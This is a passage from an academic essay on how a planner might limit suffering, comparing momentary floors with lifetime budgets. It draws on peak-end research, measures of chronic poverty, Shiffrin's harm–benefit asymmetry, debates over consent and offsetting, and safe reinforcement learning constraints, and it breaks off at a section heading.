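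Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one would have minimised their pain. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of the fact. In a second experiment without live ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

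People are not always the best judges of their own pain, so the students' judgment does not show that the long trial was better for them. They tended to say that it had caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right, since it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept their hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel.

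They explain this by the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and largely neglect its duration. The series 2-5-8 scores 8 by this rule, while 2-5-8-4 scores 6.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients, who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that took between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated with the pain at its peak and during the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad. The doctors and nurses who watched judged the pain in the same way, so a planner would not avoid the problem by asking observers instead.

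Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) later tested a practical use of this finding in *Memories of colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the normal one. Afterwards, patients rated the whole experience at 4.4 and 4.9 respectively.

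This trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people can prefer more pain. The modified procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, and average pain in that group was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 units for the modified procedure and 99 for the normal one, so the group that remembered the procedure more favorably had not clearly suffered more. Patients' ratings correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), so memory did not depend only on the peak and the end. The ratings hardly correlated with duration (0.10).

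All these episodes last minutes, so the findings may not extend to a whole life. Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to count when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated, and somebody who has been ill for ten years is unlikely to overlook how long the illness has lasted.

Setting a floor on remembered suffering would still be risky. Suppose a planner caps it at 5 and estimates it by averaging the suffering in the worst period and the last. Late agony scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and fails. If the planner adds an eleventh period at −1, the score falls to (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and the path passes, although the person has now suffered 9 units instead of 8. Adding a mild period may also be much easier than preventing the agony.

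In a 1997 paper with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, Kahneman distinguished "experienced utility", the balance of pleasure and pain as people live through it, from "decision utility", the weight they give to outcomes when they choose. He thought experienced utility mattered more. This seems right for a suffering floor, but a bad memory can still be painful to recall and can keep people away from care they need. The planner can count such effects in the periods when they occur. In the colonoscopy trial, 45 per cent of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. Return rates were 53 per cent with the gentler ending and 48 per cent without it, a gap that could easily be chance. The effect was significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' histories and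 diagnoses.

### Severity against duration

Accurate measurements of every moment would not settle how much weight to give severity relative to duration. People who work on farm animal welfare disagree sharply on this question. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk concentrate on animals' everyday lives and give less attention to transport and slaughter, which are brief. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues hold that preventing the most extreme pain is more urgent than relieving milder pain, however long the milder pain lasts. If a chicken's slaughter takes 30 seconds, the rest of her life is 135,360 times as long. Under Bentham's rule of multiplying intensity by duration, her slaughter matters as much as everything before it only if it is 135,360 times as bad as an average moment on the farm.

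The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld rejects Bentham's rule. He argues that the urgency of preventing suffering grows faster than its intensity, so that one hour of very intense suffering can be worse than far more than four hours at a quarter of that intensity. We can express this view by raising each suffering cost to a power a before adding:

c_0^a + c_1^a + … + c_T^a.

When a = 1, this is the ordinary sum. Higher values of a give more weight to severe periods and can reverse the ranking of chronic and early operation.

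| Power | Chronic (ten periods at −3) | Early operation (one period at −8) | Worse life |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 30 | 8 | chronic |
| a = 2 | 90 | 64 | chronic |
| a = 3 | 270 | 512 | early operation |

The switch comes at about a = 2.35. As a increases further, duration matters less, and in the limit only the worst period counts, as under a momentary floor. So a suffering budget and a momentary floor are two ends of one range, and someone who finds both too extreme can choose a power in between.

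Raising intensity to any finite power a still lets enough mild suffering outweigh agony. With a = 3, 513 periods at −1 are worse than one at −8. Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, denies that any amount of mild suffering could be as bad as a single instance of extreme suffering. His view gives a floor the absolute priority it needs, but a planner that accepted it would devote all its resources to the most extreme pain and none to the rest for as long as any extreme pain remained.

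Michael Huemer, writing about pleasure, suspects that intuitions like these come from our inability to imagine very long times. Fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any length of mild pleasure, but a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. If ecstasy really were in a different class, shortening it should not change the comparison. The same test works well for pain. Few people who would accept any number of headaches to avoid a year of torture would accept a lifetime of headaches to avoid a millisecond of torture.

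Surveys don't settle how to add up suffering either. People who have never had a severe health condition usually rate it as worse than patients who live with it do, and the gap widens with severity. Outsiders may exaggerate, or patients may have forgotten what good health was like. In a choice experiment by Marcel Jonker and Richard Norman, most respondents seemed to add severity and duration, and only a minority multiplied them as Bentham's rule requires.

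The Welfare Footprint Project, which Schuck-Paim runs with Wladimir Alonso, measures suffering without choosing a power. Its researchers estimate how long an animal spends in pain at each of four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling (preventing most forms of functioning or enjoyment) and excruciating. They report the four durations instead of combining them into one number. If, for every intensity, one option involves less time in pain at or above that intensity than another, it is better whatever the weights. Otherwise, someone has to choose weights before the options can be compared. This is true of chronic and early operation, because one involves longer pain and the other worse pain. With this method, researchers can postpone the moral choice while keeping it visible, and people with different weights can use the same data.

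### Poverty over time as a model

Economists who study poverty over many years face the same problem. They start with a poverty line z and a person's income x_t in each period t from 1 to T. The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes two methods. The components approach averages income over all periods and then compares the average with the line. The spells approach compares each period's income with the line and then adds up the periods below it.

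A lifetime floor corresponds to the components approach, and a suffering budget corresponds to the spells approach. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that the spells approach assumes income in one period cannot substitute for income in another.

The two methods can give very different results for the same people. In *Empirical Issues in Lifetime Poverty Measurement*, Hoy, Thompson and Zheng (2010) followed the incomes of 1,494 Americans over 26 years. About 40 per cent were poor in at least one year, and on average 6.87 per cent were poor in any given year, but only 3.28 per cent had an average income below the poverty line over the whole period. If the poverty line were used as the floor, about twelve times as many people would have fallen below a momentary floor as below a lifetime one.

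The components approach makes sense for money because people can save and borrow, at least in principle. People can't draw on future happiness to relieve suffering now, which is a reason to prefer the spells approach for suffering. Later happiness might still compensate for agony in some other way.

There are also intermediate positions. *Measuring Chronic Poverty* replaces the ordinary average with a general mean:

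((x_1^β + … + x_T^β)/T)^(1/β).

At β = 1, this mean is the ordinary average. As β falls, bad periods pull it down further, and as β tends to −∞ it approaches the lowest value. Suppose the line is 4 and someone's incomes are 1 and 9. The ordinary average is 5, above the line, but at β = −1 the mean is 1.8, well below it. Incomes must be positive, so a welfare scale that runs below zero would need a new zero point.

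Three measures within the spells approach treat repetition differently. All three start with the shortfall in each period, p_t, which is zero above the line and otherwise equals ((z − x_t)/z)^a. The exponent a has the same effect here as it did for suffering.

Foster (2007), in *A Class of Chronic Poverty Measures*, adds a duration cutoff τ to the poverty line. A person's score is

(p_1 + … + p_T)/T

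if the share of periods spent in poverty is at least τ, and zero otherwise. The order of the periods makes no difference. If τ is 0.25, someone who is poor in one period out of ten scores zero, however deep the poverty was.

Michael Hoy and Buhong Zheng's measure combines spells and components:

m(v_1p_1 + … + v_Tp_T) + (1 − m)p(x̄),

where p(x̄) is the shortfall of average income, m lies between 0 and 1, and the weights v_t add up to 1. With m = 1 only the separate periods count, and with m = 0 only the average does. Two axioms shape the weights. The early-poverty axiom requires that they never rise over time, so that poverty in childhood counts at least as much as poverty later. The chronic-poverty axiom says that two equal spells are worse the closer together they are, if one moves them towards each other by equal steps. This requires weights that fall slowly at first and faster later.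 Hoy and colleagues give an example with four periods and weights of 0.325, 0.282, 0.230 and 0.163. Shortfalls of 0, 4, 4 and 0 then score 2.05, while 4, 0, 0 and 4 score 1.95. Ordinary discounting violates the chronic-poverty axiom because its weights fall fastest at the start.

Bossert, Chakravarty and d'Ambrosio (2010), in *Poverty and Time*, weight each period by D_t, the length of the unbroken spell to which it belongs:

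(D_1p_1 + … + D_Tp_T)/T.

They prove that only this measure satisfies three axioms. First, a single period's score is its shortfall. Second, if a person is poor throughout, the scores of the earlier and later parts add up to the score of the whole. Third, where a period out of poverty separates two stretches, the overall score is the average of their scores, weighted by length. Shortfalls of 1/3, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 0 score 1.27, but moving the zero to second place reduces the score to 0.82. An earlier version, by Bossert, Chakravarty and D'Ambrosio (2008), multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for every extra period in a spell, which gives long spells far more weight.

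The next table applies these rules to the suffering costs of three of the four paths, with c_t in place of p_t. The fourth path, Steady, scores zero under every rule. Higher numbers are worse, and numbers are comparable only within a row. The Hoy and Zheng row uses m = 1 and weights proportional to the square root of 1 − t/(T + 1), the same family of weights as in the example above.

| Rule | Early operation | Chronic | Late agony |
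|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| Sum of cubes | 512 | 270 | 512 |
| Peak-end | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Foster, τ = 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hoy and Zheng | 1.13 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Bossert and colleagues | 0.8 | 30 | 0.8 |

Foster's measure would give early operation and late agony a score of zero even if the worst period were at −800. That may be reasonable for deciding who needs long-term support, but it makes the measure useless as protection against brief agony. The peak-end rule makes agony at the end twice as bad as agony at the beginning, while Hoy and Zheng's weights make it less than a third as bad.

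Part of the case for giving extra weight to early or persistent poverty disappears when the planner measures welfare instead of income. Hoy and colleagues argue that childhood poverty can reduce how much people later enjoy any given income. Income figures don't include this effect, but w_t would, so extra weight on early suffering would count the same harm twice. Bossert and colleagues argue that the effects of poverty build up as people lose assets, health and motivation. Much of this would also show up in later values of w_t. Justifying extra weight on consecutive bad periods would still require an argument that an unbroken run of suffering is worse than the same moments spread out, even if every moment feels the same.

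Spell weights also make the score jump at the line. If the sixth period of chronic rises from −3 to 0, the single spell of ten periods splits into spells of five and four, and the score on Bossert and colleagues' measure falls from 30 to 12.3. If that period rises only to −0.01, the score is still about 27. A planner that used this measure could greatly reduce the score by lifting people just over the line for one period at a time.

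Dividing by T also means that adding milder suffering can lower the score, as it can under the peak-end rule. Suppose late agony continues for two more periods, one at 0 and one at −1. Total suffering rises from 8 to 9, but the score falls from 0.8 to 0.75 because the total is now divided by twelve instead of ten. Averages are useful for comparing countries whose surveys cover different numbers of years, but a limit on one person's suffering should use a total.

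The choice of measure changes results in real data too. Asiamah, in *Chronic Child Poverty and Later Life Outcomes*, compared American children born between 1968 and 1973 over their first ten years. The 1973 cohort had more chronic poverty than the 1969 cohort when every spell counted equally, but less when consecutive spells counted for more. Few comparisons can be settled without choosing a measure. Among people who had been poor at least once, Hoy and colleagues could rank only 11 per cent of pairs the same way under every possible set of time weights. Requiring both of Hoy and Zheng's axioms raised the figure to 49 per cent, and to 66 per cent if deeper poverty also counted disproportionately.

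Measures can be compared by how well they predict later harm, but Asiamah found that none was consistently best. A simple count of poor years had the strongest association with schooling completed by age 25, and Bossert and colleagues' measure had the weakest. For employment at 30, it was the other way round. Even a measure that predicted every later outcome would not show how bad the poor years were for the child at the time.

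## When short severe suffering buys a later benefit

Suppose again that a patient has only two options. Early operation includes one period at −8 but totals 46, while the chronic option never falls below −3 but totals −30. A strict momentary floor at −4 rules out the operation and leaves her with 76 fewer units of welfare, although it is meant to protect her. This is the main objection to momentary floors.

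The argument from compensation applies in full here, because the patient who bears the pain also gets the benefit.

Lowering the floor does not solve the problem. A floor at −8 would permit this operation but forbid one that reached −8.1, however good the later periods were. A floor low enough to permit every useful treatment would also let a planner inflict the same pain on someone who gets no later benefit from it.

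The objection assumes that the pain is unavoidable. With a better anaesthetic, the hospital might keep the operation at −4, which would satisfy the floor and raise the total to 50. A floor gives the planner a strong reason to look for such an option first, but the objection still holds when there isn't one.

### What the ordeal achieves

Compared with the chronic option, the operation adds 5 units of suffering in the first period, removes 27 over the next nine, and adds 54 units of happiness, for a net gain of 76. Even someone who gives happiness no weight has a reason to choose the operation, because it cuts total suffering from 30 to 8.

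The same operation is harder to justify over other alternatives. It has the higher total in every row below, but its effect on the patient differs from row to row.

| Without the operation | Total welfare | Total suffering | What the operation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later crisis: seven periods at +6, then three at −8 | 18 | 24 | averts worse suffering |
| Chronic: ten periods at −3 | −30 | 30 | averts milder but much longer suffering |
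| Brief illness: two periods at −3, then eight at +6 | 42 | 6 | averts a lesser harm |
| Steady: ten periods at +2 | 20 | 0 | brings a pure benefit |

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that these differences matter morally. She holds that we may generally harm someone without their consent to prevent a greater harm to them, but not to give them a pure benefit. She developed the view for lawsuits in which a child with a painful congenital condition seeks damages for having been born, even though the child's life is worth living. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* sets out her cases. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water. Burning someone's arm to save his face from the fire also seems permissible, but burning it to make his face staggeringly attractive does not.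 And if a rich man gives away his money by dropping gold bricks from a balloon, a person whose arm he breaks can demand damages even if the gold is worth more to her than the arm.

Shiffrin rejects the idea that harm and benefit lie on a single scale. If they did, a fall from 422 to 421 on that scale would be a harm and a rise from −5 to 0 would be a benefit, and it would be hard to explain why harms matter more than benefits. She sees harms as conditions, such as pain or death, in which a person's circumstances conflict sharply with their will.

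The handout also raises several objections. The man in the balloon risked killing someone, which is wrong whatever the gold is worth. A single scale could also produce an asymmetry if losses counted for more than equal gains. Or hypothetical consent might explain the difference, since almost anyone would accept a broken arm to avoid drowning, while people differ about whether they would accept one for gold. Shiffrin answers that the asymmetry remains even when consent is equally likely in both cases. The burned arm example supports her better than the gold bricks do, because it involves no risk of death and no comparison between money and injury.

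Under Shiffrin's principle, a planner could impose the operation to avert the later crisis but not to improve on steady. It also couldn't impose the operation to avert the brief illness, because the operation causes 8 units of suffering to prevent 6. Chronic is less clear, because simple addition makes it the greater harm, but raising each suffering value to a power above about 2.35 makes the operation the greater harm. Applying the principle here requires a way to compare severity with duration, which it doesn't supply.

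### Consent, and its withdrawal

Shiffrin's principle covers what a planner may do without consent. A patient who understands the operation can agree to it for a pure benefit, as people agree to painful cosmetic surgery. If the floor protects a claim she has against the planner, it seems she can waive that claim.

Her agreement does not remove every reason for the floor. Bou-Habib's worry about indifference is much weaker when the planner is doing what she asked, and she exercises her autonomy by choosing. But his other reason, that suffering is bad whoever has it, still applies because she is at −8, so the planner should reduce the pain if it can.

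The drowning man can't say what he wants, so his rescuer has to guess. But a competent adult who refuses surgery has answered, and doctors normally respect the refusal even when surgery would prevent greater harm. Likewise, if the patient prefers the chronic option, the planner should let her have it.

The decision is harder when someone agrees to an ordeal beforehand and then begs for it to stop. Ethicists call an advance instruction to ignore one's later wishes a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (Burcher, 2013) applies the idea to birth plans, which women write knowing that labour may affect their ability to make and communicate decisions. Burcher concludes that a woman's clear choices during labour should override the plan, even though her capacity is reduced. In a later piece for obstetricians,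 Burcher explains that neither the woman nor her doctor should treat the plan as binding, because nobody can foresee the course of a labour.

Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent*, guidance for doctors, similarly advises that if a patient asks a doctor to stop a procedure, the doctor should stop as soon as it is safe and then explain what will happen if it is not finished.

When the patient pleads, she knows what −8 feels like. She could only imagine it when she made her earlier choice, though she chose calmly and may have predicted that she would plead. A commenter on *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay arguing that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, expects that many people would change their minds after a few seconds of torture. The commenter adds that if each moment of consciousness were a different person, imposing pain on one's later self would resemble imposing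 it on someone else. Few people accept that view of the self, but they can still agree that the person in pain has the best evidence of how bad it is. Asking her afterwards won't settle the matter, because people remember pain unreliably.

If the patient uses her right to stop, she can end up worse off than if she had never started. Suppose she stops halfway through the first period and goes back to −3. That period averages −5.5 and her total is −32.5. Even so, offering her the operation has a higher expected total than chronic unless she is more than about 97 per cent likely to stop.

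The phrase "as soon as it is safe" also fits Shiffrin's principle. After a surgeon has opened the patient's abdomen, stopping immediately could do more harm than continuing. The surgeon may therefore continue for long enough to prevent that harm, and preventing it justifies the extra minutes, rather than the patient's earlier consent.

### Infants and animals

Infants and animals can't agree to an ordeal. The philosopher Bernard Rollin told dvm360, a magazine for vets, that a person with cancer may accept six months of chemotherapy for five or ten more years of life, but an animal seems unable to conceive of that exchange. He therefore asks vets to weigh the animal's quality of life against the risks and benefits of treatment. An owner who can't bear to lose a pet may also keep it alive for the owner's sake. One individual then suffers for another's benefit, so the ordinary argument for a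 floor applies.

Rollin's point shows that an animal cannot choose the exchange, but it can still benefit from it. A dog with a mended leg is better off whether or not it understood the surgery. The pain may be worse for a dog that doesn't know it will end, but the planner can account for this by recording a lower w_t.

Under Shiffrin's principle, which is a sensible default for both groups, the planner may impose an ordeal to prevent greater harm but not to bring a pure benefit. This allows vaccinating a baby against a painful disease but rules out painful surgery to make a healthy baby prettier. A baby who cries at the needle is showing that it hurts, not deciding to refuse the vaccine.

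Treatment that only prolongs life is harder to classify as preventing a harm or providing a benefit. If death is a harm, as Shiffrin believes, chemotherapy prevents a greater harm than it causes. Rollin doubts that an animal can value life in itself. If he is right, the extra months may be only a benefit to a dog, so several weeks of severe pain would be hard to justify. Death is easier to count as a harm for an infant, who would have grown into someone with plans.

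### Whether happiness can make up for agony

Chosen over steady, the operation prevents no suffering at all. It is worthwhile only if later happiness can make up for agony.

Most utilitarians assume that a large enough later benefit can outweigh short severe suffering. Some suffering-focused utilitarians reply that this does not follow merely from adding up everyone's welfare and preferring more of it to less. Welfare must also behave like ordinary numbers, so that enough small goods always exceed any bad. We could instead describe each outcome by a pair (S, H), where S is the number of periods of catastrophic suffering and H is the total welfare of all other periods. The outcome with the lower S is better, and H only breaks ties. These pairs can be added and ranked consistently, yet no increase in H makes up for one more period of catastrophic suffering.

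If suffering below −4 counts as catastrophic, early operation is (1, 54), steady is (0, 20) and chronic is (0, −30). Steady ranks first, chronic second and early operation last. A momentary floor also puts chronic above early operation, but this method, unlike a floor, can still rank the options when all of them include catastrophic suffering.

The ranking's defenders also offer a thought experiment, since consistency alone does not make the ranking right. It involves a chooser who reasons perfectly, knows how every experience feels, cares only about their own pleasure and pain, and will live through every life in the outcome. Utilitarians should therefore regard what is best for this chooser as best overall. Would any amount of happiness afterwards be enough for the chooser to accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture? Someone who thinks not has a reason to deny that happiness can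 always compensate for suffering.

Many people would refuse, but Huemer's doubt about our ability to imagine very long times applies here too. Some amount of happiness might be enough even if no amount we can picture seems like enough. The example also involves 70 years of torture. People who refuse that might accept 70 minutes, and even defenders of the argument may be unsure about a microsecond. The example therefore gives little support to a floor that rules out even a single bad period.

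Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities uses a milder case. Tortured Tim is in extraordinary physical pain but still has friends, love and knowledge. Fischer thinks it would be irrational for Tim to accept days of torture now in exchange for the same number of normal days at the end of his life. That seems right, but early operation offers nine very good periods for one bad one. Tim's case shows that severe pain should count for more than an equal time of normal life, but not that accepting such pain for a later benefit is never worthwhile. A commenter imagines that Tim's pain comes from frostbite on a polar expedition for which he and his closest friends have trained for years, and suspects that some people would judge this case quite differently.

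Some defenders of the non-offsetting view replace the sudden break with a curve. On their view, the happiness needed to compensate for pain rises faster and faster as the pain approaches a threshold, and beyond the threshold no amount is enough. Suppose the threshold is at −8 and compensating for one period of suffering s takes 8s/(8 − s) units of happiness. A period at −4 then needs 8 units, one at −7 needs 56 and one at −7.9 needs 632. The operation brings 54 units of later happiness, so it could compensate for a period only slightly better than −7. Because the available happiness is limited, the practical floor would lie well above the theoretical one. But the thought experiment does not show that the required happiness must become infinite rather than just rise very steeply.

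Ajantaival (2024) rejects offsetting altogether and defends minimalist views, on which a life goes better only by containing less of what is bad. On one such view, tranquilism, a person's wellbeing depends on how free they are from cravings to change their present experience. Pleasure can help by preventing or relieving cravings, but a perfectly content person lacks nothing without it. Ajantaival's main example is a "rollercoaster life" with long stretches of unbearable agony and enough pleasure to give it a high total. He denies that this life is better than a completely untroubled one.

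But minimalism doesn't support a strict floor. Ajantaival accepts that severe suffering can outweigh milder suffering. A minimalist who also adds up suffering over time would choose the operation over the chronic option, because it reduces total suffering from 30 to 8, and would choose the steady option over the operation. So someone can reject offsetting completely and still agree that the floor gives the wrong answer in the case that began this dispute.

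Minimalism seems implausible when the suffering is trivial. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* describes a case where people get one pinprick and then, just before death, more bliss than all humans have felt so far. The pinprick seems well worth it. A commenter replies that looking forward to the bliss would relieve a lifetime of fear about death, which a minimalist can count as a benefit. But the exchange still seems worthwhile if nobody knows about the bliss in advance, or if the recipients are babies too young to fear death.

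Theron Pummer's *Lopsided Lives* (2017) starts from the plausible idea that a life with no pleasure and enough pain cannot be very good, however much knowledge or friendship it contains. Suppose this limit applies only once pain reaches some amount P, and two lives differ only by a tiny amount of pain, with one just below P and the other exactly at it. If both gain the same enormous amount of knowledge and friendship, the first can become as good as we like while the second stays capped. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it implausible that so small a difference in pain could matter so much.

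Capping the contribution of these other goods in every life creates the opposite problem. In one of Pummer's examples, raising them from 5 units to 200 increases what they add to a life from 300 to 999, but raising them from 500 units to 20 million adds less than 0.01. He thinks such difficulties favour hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter.

The argument doesn't rule out later pleasure compensating for pain, but the charge of hypersensitivity also applies to a threshold within experience. If no happiness can make up for a period at −4.1 but a modest amount can make up for one at −4, a difference of a tenth of a unit has an unlimited effect on how good a life can be. A designer can avoid this charge by treating the floor as a rule for planners instead of a claim about value, since useful rules often draw sharp lines. But then the designer can't defend the rule by saying that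 no happiness can compensate for suffering below the line.

### Small steps from torture to mild pain

The sequence argument is a stronger challenge to the idea that suffering can be too bad for happiness to offset. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* starts with a headache as bad as torture, at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches at 99,999 units would surely be worse than that one, and twenty-five at 99,998 would be worse than those five. Each step reduces the pain by one unit and multiplies the number of headaches by five. After 99,900 steps the headaches are mild, at 100 units each, and their number has nearly 70,000 digits. If each step makes things worse, that many mild headaches are worse than one torture. If enough happiness can outweigh that many mild headaches, it can also outweigh the torture.

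A momentary floor rejects one of these steps. With f = −4, it forbids a single period at −4.1 but permits any number at −4. Suppose a patient can have either one period at −4.1 followed by nine at +6, for a total of 49.9, or ten periods at −4, for a total of −40. The floor selects the second option. This is even harder to accept than the choice of chronic, because the forbidden pain is barely worse than the permitted pain.

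Defenders of a threshold can argue that the sequence includes a real break. If Davies is right that a small increase can make pain intolerable, the step across that line is unlike the others. Small steps in heat may also not be small steps in pain, since warming water by one degree may add almost no pain at one temperature and a great deal at another. But the sequence can use small steps in how bad the pain feels instead. Defenders then have to say that two pains can feel almost equally bad even though any number of the milder pains is better than one of the worse pains.

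A version of the argument with risk applies even if there are gaps between intensities of pain. In this version, a person starts out certain to suffer the worst pain that happiness can offset. Each exchange raises by one in a million the chance that they will instead suffer the mildest pain that happiness can't offset, and improves the rest of their life enormously. If each exchange is an improvement, a million of them lead to certain pain that happiness supposedly can't offset. A defender has to reject one of these exchanges or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

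Magnus Vinding suggests that enough pain at one level can outweigh pain at the next, but that no amount can outweigh pain several levels higher. In the comments on *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, its author replies that the levels can be linked. If a thousand pains at each level are worse than one at the next, then a billion pains at the lowest level are worse than one pain three levels up. Vinding's view therefore has to give up transitivity (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C) or leave some options unranked. Either would be awkward for a planner that has to choose.

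The essay quotes Simon Knutsson, who describes another way some suffering could be impossible to compensate for. The value of happiness might grow more and more slowly towards a ceiling of, say, 1 million units, so it could never make up for suffering that counts for 2 million. Someone who holds this view can accept every step from torture to mild pain, because the steps compare suffering only with other suffering. The essay objects that once happiness was at its ceiling, no further happiness could make up for even a headache.

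The sequence argument makes it hard to defend giving pain just below a line absolute priority over any amount of pain just above it. A strict momentary floor does this, so its defenders have to appeal to something other than the value of the person's own life, such as the danger of letting planners decide which agonies are worthwhile. The argument still allows agony to count for more than in proportion to its intensity. A very steep weight on severe pain is consistent with every step of the argument and leads to nearly the same choices as a strict floor in ordinary cases.

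### Exceptions to the floor

A designer who wants to keep the floor but permit useful ordeals could allow a breach in one of the following circumstances:

- It reduces the total time that the person spends below the floor.
- The person consents.
- It goes no lower than −8 and lasts no longer than one period.
- It reduces the person's total suffering.

The table shows the results.

| Choice | Less time below the floor | Consent | Depth and duration cap | Less total suffering |
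|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early operation instead of later crisis | permitted | permitted if she agrees | permitted | permitted |
| Early operation instead of chronic | forbidden | permitted if she agrees | permitted | permitted |
| Early operation instead of brief illness | forbidden | permitted if she agrees | permitted | forbidden |
| Early operation instead of steady | forbidden | permitted if she agrees | permitted | forbidden |
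| Late agony instead of steady | forbidden | permitted if she agrees | permitted | forbidden |

Reducing time below the floor is the most cautious exception, and it keeps the idea that suffering below −4 is special. But it doesn't answer the main objection, because chronic never goes below −4.

Consent answers it for a competent adult, but an infant with the same disease cannot consent and would be left at −3 for life. Because consent can be revoked, it also works better when the pain comes first, even though the totals are the same in either order. A patient who withdraws from an early operation gives up the good periods that would have followed. A patient who agrees to late agony has already had nine good periods when she withdraws, so a planner that respects her decision must still find a way to relieve her.

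On its own, the cap is little more than a lower floor with a time limit. It permits everything in the table because it does not depend on the reason for the breach. It would let a planner put someone at −8 for a period even if that person gained nothing. If it applied to each breach separately, it would also permit agony in every second period of a life.

The total-suffering test comes closest to Shiffrin's distinction and doesn't depend on whether happiness can offset agony. But because it simply adds up the suffering in each period, it would permit a single period at −29 to avert chronic suffering. If each period's suffering were cubed before adding, the test would forbid the early operation instead.

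The best rule probably combines these exceptions. Without consent, a breach of the momentary floor would have to reduce the person's own suffering and stay within a fixed depth. If the person consents and can withdraw that consent, a pure benefit could also justify the breach. This rule permits an early operation for an infant who would otherwise suffer chronically, but not for one whose life would otherwise be steady. An adult could choose the operation in either case.

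Any such rule gives the planner more discretion than a floor would. The operation is certain to cause pain, but its benefit is only predicted. Suppose it works only one time in five and otherwise leaves the patient at −3. Expected suffering is then 8 + 0.8 × 27 = 29.6, which is below 30, so a rule based on expected suffering would allow the operation even though it usually makes the patient worse off. A careful designer would require much better odds or ask for the patient's consent.

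### When every option breaches the floor

Sometimes no option meets the floor, so the designer needs a way to rank breaches. Suppose a patient with a painful disease can choose from three treatments. Each leaves her at +2 except in the periods shown, and the floor is −4.

| Treatment | Bad periods | Lowest level | Periods below the floor | Separate breaches | Total suffering | Total shortfall below −4 |
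|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | two at −7, far apart | −7 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Continuous | three at −6 in a row | −6 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Extended | two pairs at −5, far apart | −5 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

Minimising depth selects the extended treatment, minimising duration selects the sharp one and minimising the number of breaches selects the continuous one.

Minimising depth is closest to the purpose of a momentary floor, because it keeps the worst moment as near to the threshold as possible. But a planner using this rule would choose fifty periods at −5 over one at −5.1, so the sequence argument applies again. Minimising duration ignores how far below the floor a period falls, so the planner would choose one period at −800 over two at −5. Counting breaches is worse still, since the planner has no reason to end an agony that has begun and would prefer ten unbroken periods of agony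 to two separate ones.

Adding up the shortfalls avoids these extremes. The planner calculates the shortfall below the floor in each period, max(0, f − w_t), and chooses the option with the smallest total. The total is zero exactly when no period falls below the floor, so the planner can use the same measure before and after a breach becomes unavoidable. Here the planner chooses the extended treatment. A designer who thinks deep breaches are disproportionately bad can raise each shortfall to a power greater than one before adding.

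This measure ignores everything above −4, so it scores ten periods at −4 the same as ten at +6. Total suffering is a reasonable tie-breaker and would rank the sharp treatment above the continuous one. But early operation and late agony tie on both measures. Postponing the agony leaves nine periods in which someone might find a way to prevent it, which is a reason to wait if a new treatment is likely. If the patient can decide for herself, her preference should settle the choice.

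## Guarantees for every life and guarantees on average

So far the planner has usually known which welfare path each choice would produce. Real treatments can go well or badly, so one policy can lead to many paths, only some of which respect a limit. Besides choosing between moments and lifetimes, a designer must therefore choose whether the limit should hold in expectation (on average over the possible paths), with high probability (on all but a small share of them) or almost surely (with probability one).

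### Six kinds of limit

The two choices sort the seven common constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues as follows.

| | In expectation | With high probability | Almost surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | a cap on the expected cost of each period | a cap on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state | a fixed cap on the cost of each period; a cap that changes from period to period |
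| Whole life | a cap on expected total cost; a cap on the expected number of periods in unsafe states | none of the seven | a cap on total cost |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) provides the missing kind of guarantee, which caps the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold.

We write C for a person's total suffering, c_0 + … + c_T, and E for the average over possible paths, weighted by their probability. The number δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. With a floor at −4 and a budget B, the six limits are:

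| | In expectation | With high probability | Almost surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | E[c_t] ≤ 4 for every t | P[c_t ≤ 4 for every t] ≥ 1 − δ | P[c_t ≤ 4 for every t] = 1 |
| Whole life | E[C] ≤ B | P[C ≤ B] ≥ 1 − δ | P[C ≤ B] = 1 |

A lifetime floor also comes in three strengths, with "total welfare is at least L" in place of C ≤ B.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, caps on expected totals are the most common type of constraint and per-step limits are the strictest. But a per-step limit isn't always stricter than a cap on the total, since the chronic case meets the momentary floor but exceeds the suffering budget.

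### What an expected budget permits

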